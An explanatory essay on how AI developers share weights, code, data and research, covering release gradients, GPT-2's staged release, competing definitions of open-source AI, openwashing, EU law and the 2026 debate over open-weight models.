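# Sharing AI Code, Models, Data and Research Findings: Openness, Certification and Trust

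## What is shared when an AI system is released, and with whom?

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or software code in response to a request. The organisation that builds a model, its developer, must decide how much of the work to share. It can keep everything in-house, sell access over the internet, or publish the model for anyone to copy, and it can make different choices for the data, code and research behind the model. People dispute these choices because publishing a model lets universities study it but also lets fraudsters alter it. Anyone who receives only part of the work has to rely on what the developer, or someone else who has examined the rest, says about it.

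Late in 2026 the most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep them on their own computers and sell access. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) add in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on a Swiss publicly built model, that even the strongest downloadable models usually come without the data, code and training recipes behind them. Downloadable models can be very large. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the French company Mistral had put the model on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models.

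### From training data to a working model

A language model starts as an architecture, a design written in code, and a huge set of numbers called weights or parameters. The weights have no useful values until training sets them. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly uncurated text from the internet, and the training code adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of high-quality examples. In the alignment stage, the developer steers the model towards answers that people prefer, often by collecting human ratings, training a second model to imitate the raters, and using its scores to adjust the language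 model. After testing the model, the developer runs it with inference code, which loads the weights, passes in a request and returns the output.

Each step leaves something that a developer can hand over or keep. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, catalogue these components and what access to each one allows. The main ones, with their limits, are:

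| Component | What a holder can do | What the holder still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, and fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour), given the architecture | See what the model learned from, or rebuild it |
| Inference code | Run the model efficiently; see which filters the developer added | Produce anything without weights |
| Training code | Study the method; train a similar model from scratch | Train without data and a great deal of computing power |
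| Intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Run half-trained versions and trace when a behaviour appeared | Repeat the training between two copies |
| Training data | Search it for private, copyrighted or test material; train on it | Use the finished model |
| Documentation | Learn what the developer reports about sources, methods and limits | Confirm the report |
| Evaluation results | Compare the developer's scores with those of other models | Repeat the tests without the test questions and the model |
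| Research findings | Apply a technique to another model | Reproduce work that depends on unpublished know-how |

The policy debate centers on weights because they are the product of training, the most expensive step. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, at $10–100 million in 2023. Someone who has the weights and the architecture can run or fine-tune the model for a tiny fraction of that. They also need inference code, but a competent programmer can write it, or have a language model write it, and it need not match the original. A developer that publishes weights but withholds its inference code therefore protects very little. Safety filters in the inference code are also easy to remove. According to Seger and colleagues, a user could remove the one in the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line.

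Code without weights is useful to far fewer people. Meta at first published the code for its language model LLaMA but restricted the weights, which mainly helped organisations that could afford to repeat the training. Today, developers more often release weights without the training code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that people who have only the weights cannot reproduce the model from scratch, because they lack the training code and data.

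A model is only one part of a chatbot, which also includes an interface, hidden standing instructions, logs of what users do, and perhaps a separate program that screens for harmful content. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) separates the model from this surrounding system, and treats documentation, safeguards and licences as attributes that each component may have or lack. A safety test of the chatbot covers the screening program too, so its result does not apply to the model when someone downloads the weights alone.

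### The range of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, based on releases between 2018 and 2022. At the closed end, a developer uses the model internally, and outsiders may not know it exists. With a hosted service, people type requests into a web page while the model stays on the developer's machines. An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to the model, so users can test it in bulk and sometimes fine-tune it. Developers can also offer structured access, in which chosen outsiders study or use the model under set conditions without receiving a copy.

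Beyond that point, the developer distributes the model itself. In a gated download, the developer releases files only to people whom it has approved or who have accepted its terms. A free download may still carry a restrictive licence. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and barred everyone from using the model's output to train other large language models. Full release makes every component public. Solaiman also lists staged release as a separate level, but it is better understood as a timetable for widening access, with a pause for review before each step.

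A developer gives up the most control when it lets people download a model instead of only using it as a hosted service. A developer that hosts its model can record what people do with it, limit how much they use it and cut off their access. It can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's computer, and it cannot recall the copy. Restricting who can access the weights slows their spread but doesn't reliably stop it. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and Solaiman reports that the weights leaked twelve days later. LLaMA's weights leaked about a week after Meta began granting access to researchers case by case.

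Parts of a single release can differ in how openly they are shared. Apertus 1.5 is among the most open models, but users must record their agreement to a use policy before they can get its weights or intermediate checkpoints. Xu and colleagues offer the code and training datasets without this requirement. Most developers instead make the weights easy to get and share little else. The chip company Nvidia falls in between. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that its Nemotron models come with much of their training data but not all of it.

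*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) shows that a model's weights can be released with little information about how it was trained. The study scored the public documents for 41 models, or groups of related models, against 24 requirements for disclosure about pre-training. The 27 open-weight entries (weights available, little else) met 5.2 requirements on average, and none provided its training code or enough information to replicate its data. The 14 open-source entries averaged 16.1. Part of that gap comes from the classification itself, because access to code and data helped decide which group a model belonged to. Even without the comparison, the open-weight group's score is low. A typical entry in it disclosed the size of its training data but not what the data consisted of.

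People who are allowed to download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, needed at least eight high-end graphics processors even in compressed form. These cost about $200,000, excluding servers. A trillion-parameter model at the same compression would need roughly 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or thirteen such processors. Renting machines by the hour lowers the barrier, and small models derived from large ones can run on a personal computer. Still, most individuals will find a hosted closed model easier to access than a large open-weight one.

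### Who has to trust whom

People need to know different things about a model depending on their role, and nearly everyone involved relies on something they cannot check. Even a developer that publishes weights relies on strangers to respect its licence, and enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, which the licence prohibited.

A business that builds a product on a hosted model must trust the developer to keep the service running and not to change the model's behaviour. If the business runs downloaded weights instead, it can freeze the version, but it must secure and monitor the system itself, and it still relies on the developer's account of how the model was made. The business's customers see even less. Solaiman and colleagues observe that an interface can hide filters and other layers between the user and the model, so a user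 may not know which system produced an answer.

Outside researchers need to know how far a model's training data overlaps with the questions used to test it, because a high score may reflect memory. Not knowing this undermines a great deal of published work. None of the 41 entries that Islam and Zaman examined fully disclosed the overlap. Rights holders, such as authors, photographers and news publishers, want to know whether a developer trained on their work and whether it honoured their requests to be excluded. An author can search the list of datasets that the Apertus team publishes, but with most other models the author has to take the developer's word or go to court.

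Governments must judge whether a model endangers the public, usually from tests that the developer designed, ran and reported. Özcan and colleagues add that outsiders cannot verify whether companies follow the safety frameworks they have published. The people with the least information are those harmed by misuse, for instance a teenager whose classmates have made fake sexual images of her. She never used the model or agreed to any terms, and she had no part in the decisions by a developer, a website and a regulator on which her safety depended.

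Public debate often confuses four different remedies: transparency, openness, assessment and certification. Suppose a developer says that it removed medical records from its training data. If it publishes a description of how it did so, that is transparency, because people get information about the dataset. If it publishes the dataset itself, that is openness. If an outside laboratory searches the dataset for medical records and reports what it found, that is an assessment. Certification goes further, because an independent body formally states that the dataset meets a published privacy standard and risks its reputation on that statement.

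None of the four guarantees another. A developer can publish trillions of words that nobody examines, and Solaiman remarked in 2023 that few tools existed for analysing such datasets. An assessor working under a confidentiality agreement can see far more than the public. A certificate may give a buyer useful assurance about a model that stays entirely closed, or it may rest on a standard too loose to provide any. Openness alone does little for the teenager and most other users, since they have neither the skill nor the machines to inspect a model. They benefit only if someone competent inspects it for them and has no reason to hide the result.

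### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The first public dispute of this kind began on 14 February 2019, when the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from eight million web pages. OpenAI withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI did release a technical paper, some code for generating text, and a much smaller model with 124 million parameters (117 million by its count at the time).

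Researchers were used to sharing such things freely, and many objected. A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the response from academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and suspected that OpenAI wanted media attention.

In May OpenAI adopted a policy it called staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its earlier stance. It published a model of 355 million parameters that month, one of 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), four outside research groups studied the larger models before their public release, an early case of structured access. The standard agreement limited partners to approved research and required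 them to report progress every four weeks and to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

OpenAI considered its partners' results in its later release decisions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI disclosed this finding but did not consider it a sufficient reason to withhold the model.

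By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is equally consistent with the view that staging gave society time to prepare and the critics' view that the model had never been very dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring relied on public forums, where state-backed groups would be unlikely to show themselves. OpenAI also could not control when others would release a similar model, which limited what delay could achieve. Students at Brown University built one and published it in August, three months before OpenAI released its own, partly to prove that they could.

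OpenAI had also chosen the partners, written the terms and set the dates itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, and that audits take place before the final stage. It argued that an auditor who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

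## Which models count as open, and why is the training data so often missing?

OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2's weights, but never the full dataset it trained them on. Whether such a model is "open source" depends on whose definition one uses. For ordinary software, the definition has been settled since 1998, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit, published its Open Source Definition. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the program, and the program must come with its source code, the text a programmer edits to change it.

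A language model has no obvious equivalent of source code. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and reading them explains little. A developer who wants the model to behave differently might change the training data, rerun the training code or fine-tune the finished weights. Several organisations have proposed tests for whether an AI model is open, and these give different results for the same models, most often because of how they treat training data.

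### The Open Source AI Definition

OSI approved version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. More than 100 people from 27 countries took part in the drafting, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). To qualify, an AI system must come with terms that let everyone:

- use it for any purpose, without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
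- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it for any purpose, with or without modifications.

People can only exercise these freedoms if they have the materials for changing the system, so the Open Source Initiative also lists what a developer must supply:

- **Code:** everything used to train and run the system, including the code and settings for processing and filtering the data, under a licence that OSI has approved.
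- **Parameters:** the weights and other configuration settings, under terms that OSI has approved.
- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also say where to get any data that is public or that a third party offers, even for a fee.

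The same list applies when a developer offers only "open source weights". Weights published alone therefore fail, however generous the licence.

Volunteers for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) tested the definition on existing models. OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists five that passed: Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder, Google's T5 and OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both.

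### The dispute over data

The OSI's definition does not require developers to publish their training data, and critics objected immediately. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024), published on the day of the launch, called this a gap that someone would eventually have to fill. Without the data, people cannot fully study a model or trace its biases.

In reply, the Open Source Initiative argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data. It also argues that if developers of open-source AI had to publish all their training data, they could use only material that anyone may republish. That would rule out most medical AI, for example, while closed competitors could keep training on data that can't be republished.

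The practical argument is stronger than the argument about modification, which would leave OSI little reason to require the training code either. A presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source specialists in organisations, records an objection from critics on the other side that people have made thousands of new versions of Llama without its training code or data-processing code. If the only aim were to let people modify a model, the weights would often be enough. The code and data information matter more for studying a model, and OSI accepts that training data is important for that.

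Free-software groups have not agreed on an answer either. In the same presentation, the Free Software Foundation says it would call an application nonfree if its training data had to stay private, as with medical records, though using it might be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, rejects the effort to write a new definition, and told FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID Brock and Perens Reflect on a Year of Open Source* (2025) that the original software definition still works. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original, also still opposed the new one.

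*Welcome diverse approaches to training data within a unified Open Source AI*, a compromise proposed on OSI's discussion forum, would allow proprietary data only if the developer also gave people the right and the means to rebuild the system from open data. This would help a well-funded laboratory, but most users could not exercise that right because they could not afford to repeat the pre-training.

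OSI's explanations are also stricter than its definition. In them, OSI holds that a developer "must" share any training data that people may freely copy and pass on, whereas the definition asks only for a description and directions for finding the data. On 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers approved a non-binding document, prepared with OSI's help, that removes this ambiguity. Under it, "Open Source AI" includes the full training data unless sharing is "legally or technically impossible", in which case data information can take its place. The Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that this exception is narrower than its own. A company that holds back shareable data to stay ahead of its rivals could satisfy OSI's definition but not the ministers'.

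The Open Source Initiative (OSI) may revise its definition of open source AI. Joomla Community Magazine reported a plan to update it by the last quarter of 2026, and OSI's *Open Source AI Salon* (2026) invited people to a first day of discussions in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October. Version 1.0 was still current in November, when OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported on the event.

### Tests that grade a release

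Under OSI's definition, a model is either open source or not. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* supports this approach, arguing that a blurred line would disrupt the cycle in which people build on one another's work. But buyers and researchers learn little from a yes-or-no test about the models that fail it. A model released with all its code and data fails if its licence has one unacceptable clause, just as a model released only as weights does.

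White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, published a graded alternative from the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects. They separate completeness (which parts a developer releases) from openness (whether the licences are free of restrictions). Each class includes everything in the one below it:

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
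| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card (a summary of the model's uses and limits) and data card (a summary of its data) |
| II, Open Tooling | Class III, plus code for training, testing and running the model, evaluation code and data, and supporting libraries |
| I, Open Science | Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and intermediate checkpoints |

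A release does not qualify for any class if a required part, such as the weights, has a restrictive licence. White and colleagues make an exception for the training datasets in Class I, which may have any licence or none. They recommend releasing weights under an open-data licence. Developers often use software licences such as Apache 2.0 instead, and no court has tested how well these cover weights.

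*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) grades each part of a model separately. Code runs from C1 (unreleased) to C5 (unrestricted), and data from D1 to D5. The grades in between depend mainly on the licence, which earns one point for each thing it allows: research use, any commercial use, free modification, copyright in derivative work, and releasing that work under a different licence. Five points earn a C5 or D5, four a C4 or D4, and fewer a lower grade. D2 is for data available only through a paid API.

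Researchers graded 40 influential language models released between 2019 and 2023. Weights and inference code were open about as often as they were closed. Developers were much more secretive about their fine-tuning and alignment data, and about the code and data they used to test safety. As a result, users could often download a model but not repeat the safety tests its developer had reported.

On the points system of Eiras and colleagues, a licence loses a point and counts as slightly restrictive if it is copyleft, meaning that anyone who shares a modified version must use the same licence. But OSI explicitly allows this condition and has approved several copyleft licences for software.

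The G7 document has four tiers. The top tier, Open Source AI with Open Data, requires the developer to release everything under an open-source licence. Open Source AI allows an exception for data that nobody could share. Open Weights AI requires only the weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence. Weights Available AI includes the same parts, but its licence restricts how people may use them.

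### Two models under four tests

Ai2's OLMo 3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show how much the tests differ. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, gave the OLMo family the top score, 89, when it launched its openness index. Ai2 released OLMo 3's training data, including the Dolci dataset for the later stages of training, along with its software and a full account of how Ai2 trained the model to reason. Kimi K3 has open weights but comes without its training data. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes it as a challenger to the best frontier models.

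| | OLMo 3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Released | Released |
| Training code | Released | Withheld |
| Training data | Released | Withheld |
| **OSI definition** | Passes | Fails |
| **Model Openness Framework** | Class I | Class III at best |
| **Eiras and colleagues** | Level 5 for the main parts | Level 1 for training code and data; the weights' level depends on the licence |
| **G7 tiers** | Open Source AI, possibly with Open Data | Open Weights or Weights Available, depending on the licence |

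The tests differ most in how they treat small licence conditions. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, under a standard open-source licence with an added clause requiring companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name in their product. The same clause on K3 would lower the score of its weights by at most one point on the scale of Eiras and colleagues, leaving them at the second-highest level. But the clause would also put K3 in the lowest G7 tier and outside the Model Openness Framework altogether. Without it, K3 could reach the framework's Class III, but only if Moonshot also published the required documents, including a data card. K3 would fail OSI's definition with or without the clause.

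OLMo 3's only doubtful grade concerns its data. Ai2 can put an open licence on its collection of web text, but it doesn't own the copyright in the pages themselves. White and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting datasets under any licence. The G7's top tier requires an open-source licence for the training data, and the ministers did not say whether a licence on the collection alone is enough.

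The tests disagree even more about BLOOM, a multilingual model that an international group of researchers released in 2022. Its developers shared a great deal, but their licence prohibits certain uses, so White and colleagues do not call it open. Yet BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version, appears near the top of the European Open Source AI Index, alongside Apertus and OLMo 3. A university group studying how training works may reasonably prefer BLOOM to a model released only as weights under a fully open licence, while a company planning a product may prefer the weights.

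### Openwashing

Openwashing means calling a release open when important parts are missing or restricted. The main evidence comes from Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. In 2024 they graded more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, from training data to scientific papers and licences. Many systems that developers called open source were open-weight at best. The researchers concluded that many companies were avoiding scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny by withholding information about their data. *MusGO* (2025), which adapts the method to music generators, explains that reviewers mark each aspect as closed, partial or open and publish their evidence for anyone to inspect and challenge.

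The project now continues as the European Open Source AI Index, last updated on 27 August 2026. It grades the data and weights of the original model separately from those of the version that users receive. This matters because a company can fine-tune somebody else's open model on secret data and still advertise the result as open. On its news pages, the project accused the Swiss company Proton in August 2025 of setting "a new record in open-washing" with its assistant Lumo. That December, it judged that the Mistral 3 family, from the French company Mistral, had failed to set a new standard for openness. The project dates open-washing to 2018, when Google marketed its language model BERT as open source.

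Some of the mislabelling is probably due to confusion. White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65% of models and 72% of datasets on Hugging Face had no licence. Other developers fine-tune a model that has a restrictive licence and then release the result under Apache 2.0, which they have no right to do. A business that relies on the new label could breach the original terms.

### What the label is worth in Europe

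European law gives developers another reason to claim the label. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply general-purpose AI models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. They must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* notes that the European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026.

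Article 53 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, excuses suppliers of free and open-source models from both sets of technical documentation. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. To qualify, a supplier must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information about how to use it. Eiras and colleagues pointed out that models that pose "systemic risk" may face further duties. The Act presumes such risk if training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, so the exemption benefits smaller models most.

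The legal test is therefore much closer to the G7's Open Weights tier than to OSI's definition. A company that publishes only weights under Apache 2.0 can get the same relief as Ai2, which also publishes its data. The relief is an odd reward for a weights-only release, because it removes a duty to document the model and such releases usually lack documentation. OSI has lobbied for a stricter reading. According to its *2025 annual report*, it advised Members of the European Parliament who were challenging openwashing and sent the Commission its views on how to define open-source AI.

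### Who should award the label?

Developers now mostly decide for themselves whether to call their models open. The Open Source Initiative approves legal terms but does not review individual AI systems, and it describes its own test results as "not certifications of any kind". Self-labelling works for software because anyone can read the licence and check whether the source code is there. With AI, someone must judge whether a description of the data would let a skilled person build an equivalent model, and proving that could take a training run costing millions of dollars.

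The G7 ministers kept self-declaration but asked anyone who describes an AI as open to state which components are available and with what restrictions. A false statement of this kind is easier to expose than a false claim that an AI is "open". White and colleagues go further by offering an online tool that grades releases, along with badges for models that qualify.

Arbitration by outsiders, as in the European index, removes the developer's control over the grade. It costs developers nothing, and the published evidence lets them contest mistakes. But the reviewers see only what the public sees. They can confirm that a dataset is available for download, but they cannot tell whether the developer also trained on something else. A certifier with access to the developer's training records could check this. (The nonprofit Fairly Trained already certifies a narrower point, that a developer had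 permission to use its training data.)

The objection to compulsory certification is cost. Universities and nonprofits publish the most complete models but are the least able to pay for an audit of each one. Many would have to stop calling their models open, while large companies could keep using the label. It makes more sense to require an independent check only when a developer wants a legal benefit, such as the European exemption, or a public contract reserved for open-source AI. A hobbyist could still call a small model open without a check.

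### Why developers withhold their data

Copyright law often lets developers train on texts that they may not redistribute. EU law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive covers scientific research by research organisations and heritage institutions. Article 4 covers everyone, but lets rights holders opt out. Neither gives developers a general right to republish what they collect. All Things Open, an open-source conference and publisher, warns that requiring developers to publish their training data could force them to break the law.

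Even public research projects struggle with these rules. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* drew on eight interviews with people from European initiatives and found that AI training by research institutions routinely moves outside the copyright exception for research. National laws also differ, so a picture that is free to share in one country may not be in another. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of Michelangelo's David, over which the Italian state claims rights.

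Publishing data also gives rights holders evidence for a lawsuit. Developers of music generators are especially at risk because, as *MusGO* notes, most recorded music is under copyright. A developer that documents its data honestly can face greater legal risk than one that used the same material without disclosing it.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold training data. A patient may let a hospital train a diagnostic model on her scans without agreeing to their publication, and nobody can recall a medical record after strangers have copied it. The Open Source Initiative adds that much Indigenous knowledge has protections that don't fit open licences.

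Some collections contain material that is illegal to possess. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, many of which outside organisations then confirmed. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 published a version with 2,236 links removed.

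The case supports arguments both for and against publishing training data. LAION had helped spread links to abuse images, and it could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded. But Thiel could check the dataset only because it was public. Private collections that no outsider has searched may contain similar material, and their owners have avoided the scandal that LAION faced.

Finally, companies withhold training data because of competition. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave no details of how the company built its dataset, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Choosing and cleaning data takes skill and money, and rivals could quickly copy the result. White and colleagues observe that companies seldom release the feedback they collect from chatbot users, which no rival could gather without a popular product of its own.

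Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these reasons is decisive. A company can cite privacy or copyright when it is mainly worried about competitors. The releases of OLMo and Apertus show that the legal obstacles can sometimes be overcome, though a nonprofit or publicly funded project has less to lose from sharing its methods.

### Partial remedies

A developer that cannot publish its training data can still describe it. A good description covers where the data came from, what it contains, and what the developer filtered out for quality, legal or safety reasons. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of a hospital that uses such a description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The hospital can then train its own version of the model without seeing anyone else's patient records, but it cannot check whether the original developer described its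 data truthfully. Lists of web addresses also become less reliable as pages change and disappear.

The EU's compulsory summary gives the public less information than this. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, a supplier names the large public datasets it used and describes its other sources in general terms. For web text and images that it collected itself, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer. A large newspaper can probably use the list to find out whether a supplier used its site, but a photographer with a small personal website probably cannot. Neither can learn which articles or pictures the supplier took.

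Gated access lets approved people see the data itself. Medical researchers have long worked this way. To use MIMIC, a collection of US hospital records with the names removed, they must complete a training course and sign an agreement on how they will handle the data. Outside assessors could study a model's training data on similar terms, though this would not make the model open source with open data.

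Developers can avoid much of the copyright problem by training only on works that anyone may share. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, old books and government documents. They then trained two seven-billion-parameter language models on it, one using one trillion tokens and the other two trillion.

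Both models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power on less restricted data. They did well on tests of knowledge and coding but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because ordinary conversation is rarely published under an open licence. Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher after training on about 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger of the two runs used. Open licences leave some legal doubt, because people sometimes upload work they do not own and attach a licence to it. The team tried to exclude such sources, and because it published the collection, rights holders can look for any that it missed.

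## What is gained when model weights are released?

Most releases that developers call open consist of little more than weights. Supporters argue that even these releases lower prices, protect privacy, help research and stop a few companies or governments from controlling a vital technology. Good evidence supports some of these benefits, but others rest mostly on predictions, many of them from companies with a financial interest.

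### The open letter of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Ferrari (2026) reported in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that K3 ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. The three entries above it were closed: Claude Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

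K3's success revived talk of US restrictions. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of a report by the news site Axios, officials were weighing procurement rules and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered a tougher step, adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to obtain a licence to access the laboratories' technology. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reported that White House officials also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's most powerful model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

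An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies propose a ban on open models every three to five months, according to Guancha's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, publicly opposed restrictions and said they would make the US lose the AI race.

On 24 July a group of companies and nonprofits published an open letter against such restrictions. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Microsoft published a later copy that lists about 270, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

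The signatories argue that open weights let small businesses and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier-model prices for every task. They also expect open weights to increase competition and reduce dependence on any one supplier. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They want officials to treat distillation as a normal technique and address unlawful copying through narrower rules.

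The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that closed models can also fail or leak, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. The letter contains no figures for any of the benefits, and the signatories do not promise to release anything themselves.

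Many of those who recommend releasing model weights would profit from it. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. theCUBE Research's *Jensen Just Made the Ammunition Free* compares Nvidia, whose chief executive is Jensen Huang, to an arms dealer campaigning for free ammunition. The newsletter A Letter a Day describes this as a common strategy, in which a company gives away products that are used with its own so that rivals selling those products cannot take a share of the customer's money. The newsletter puts Nvidia's investment in open-weight research and development at $26 billion.

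Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest, yet Google and OpenAI signed within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that both still depend on closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, though it says it has never sought a ban. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had kept the discussion shallow. The signatories' motives are a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though they don't make the signatories' arguments wrong.

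### Lower cost and wider access

When a developer publishes weights, any company with suitable computers can sell access to the model. These companies did not pay for the training, so competition among them should push the price down towards the cost of running the model.

Prices and usage in 2026 fit this prediction. theCUBE Research reports that K3 beat the closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a set of coding and agent tests at roughly 40% lower cost. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models handled over 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, by April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, and Airbnb chose Alibaba's Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service agent.

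The OpenRouter figures probably overstate the shift. Its customers can change models easily, and a Chinese model is not necessarily an open one. Alibaba, for instance, kept its largest models closed from late 2025. Big companies have moved much less. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) says that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that US enterprises use through APIs in their working products. (Its author works for Reflection, which signed the open letter.)

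K3's low price may also have causes besides openness. If the White House is right about distillation, Anthropic paid for some of the research behind K3. Somebody has to fund the training of each new model, and hosts that compete only on running costs don't help pay for it.

Wider access also depends on hardware. K3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into 896 blocks and activates only 16 for each token. This reduces the computation needed for a reply, but the computer must still keep all the blocks in memory. Even at four bits per parameter, K3's weights fill about 1,400 gigabytes. Holding them would take eighteen of the processors that Solaiman and colleagues priced in 2025, costing about $450,000 in total, not including servers.

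Most people can run only much smaller models themselves. Ferrari reports that laptops due in autumn 2026, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. He argues that a small model fine-tuned on an organisation's data will do its work better than a general model. This is plausible for narrow, repetitive tasks, but he offers no measurements.

### Competition and the freedom to switch

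A business that relies on a closed model can lose access to it through no fault of its own. Axios reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in summer 2026. A company running downloaded weights on its own servers would have kept using its model through such a shutdown.

Open models may help even customers who never use them, by limiting what sellers of closed models can charge. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* summarises an argument from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that a dominant seller must keep its prices down if a rival could enter the market cheaply. Open weights make entry cheap because a new host does not have to train a model. In this view, they hold prices down much as generic medicines do for brand-name drugs.

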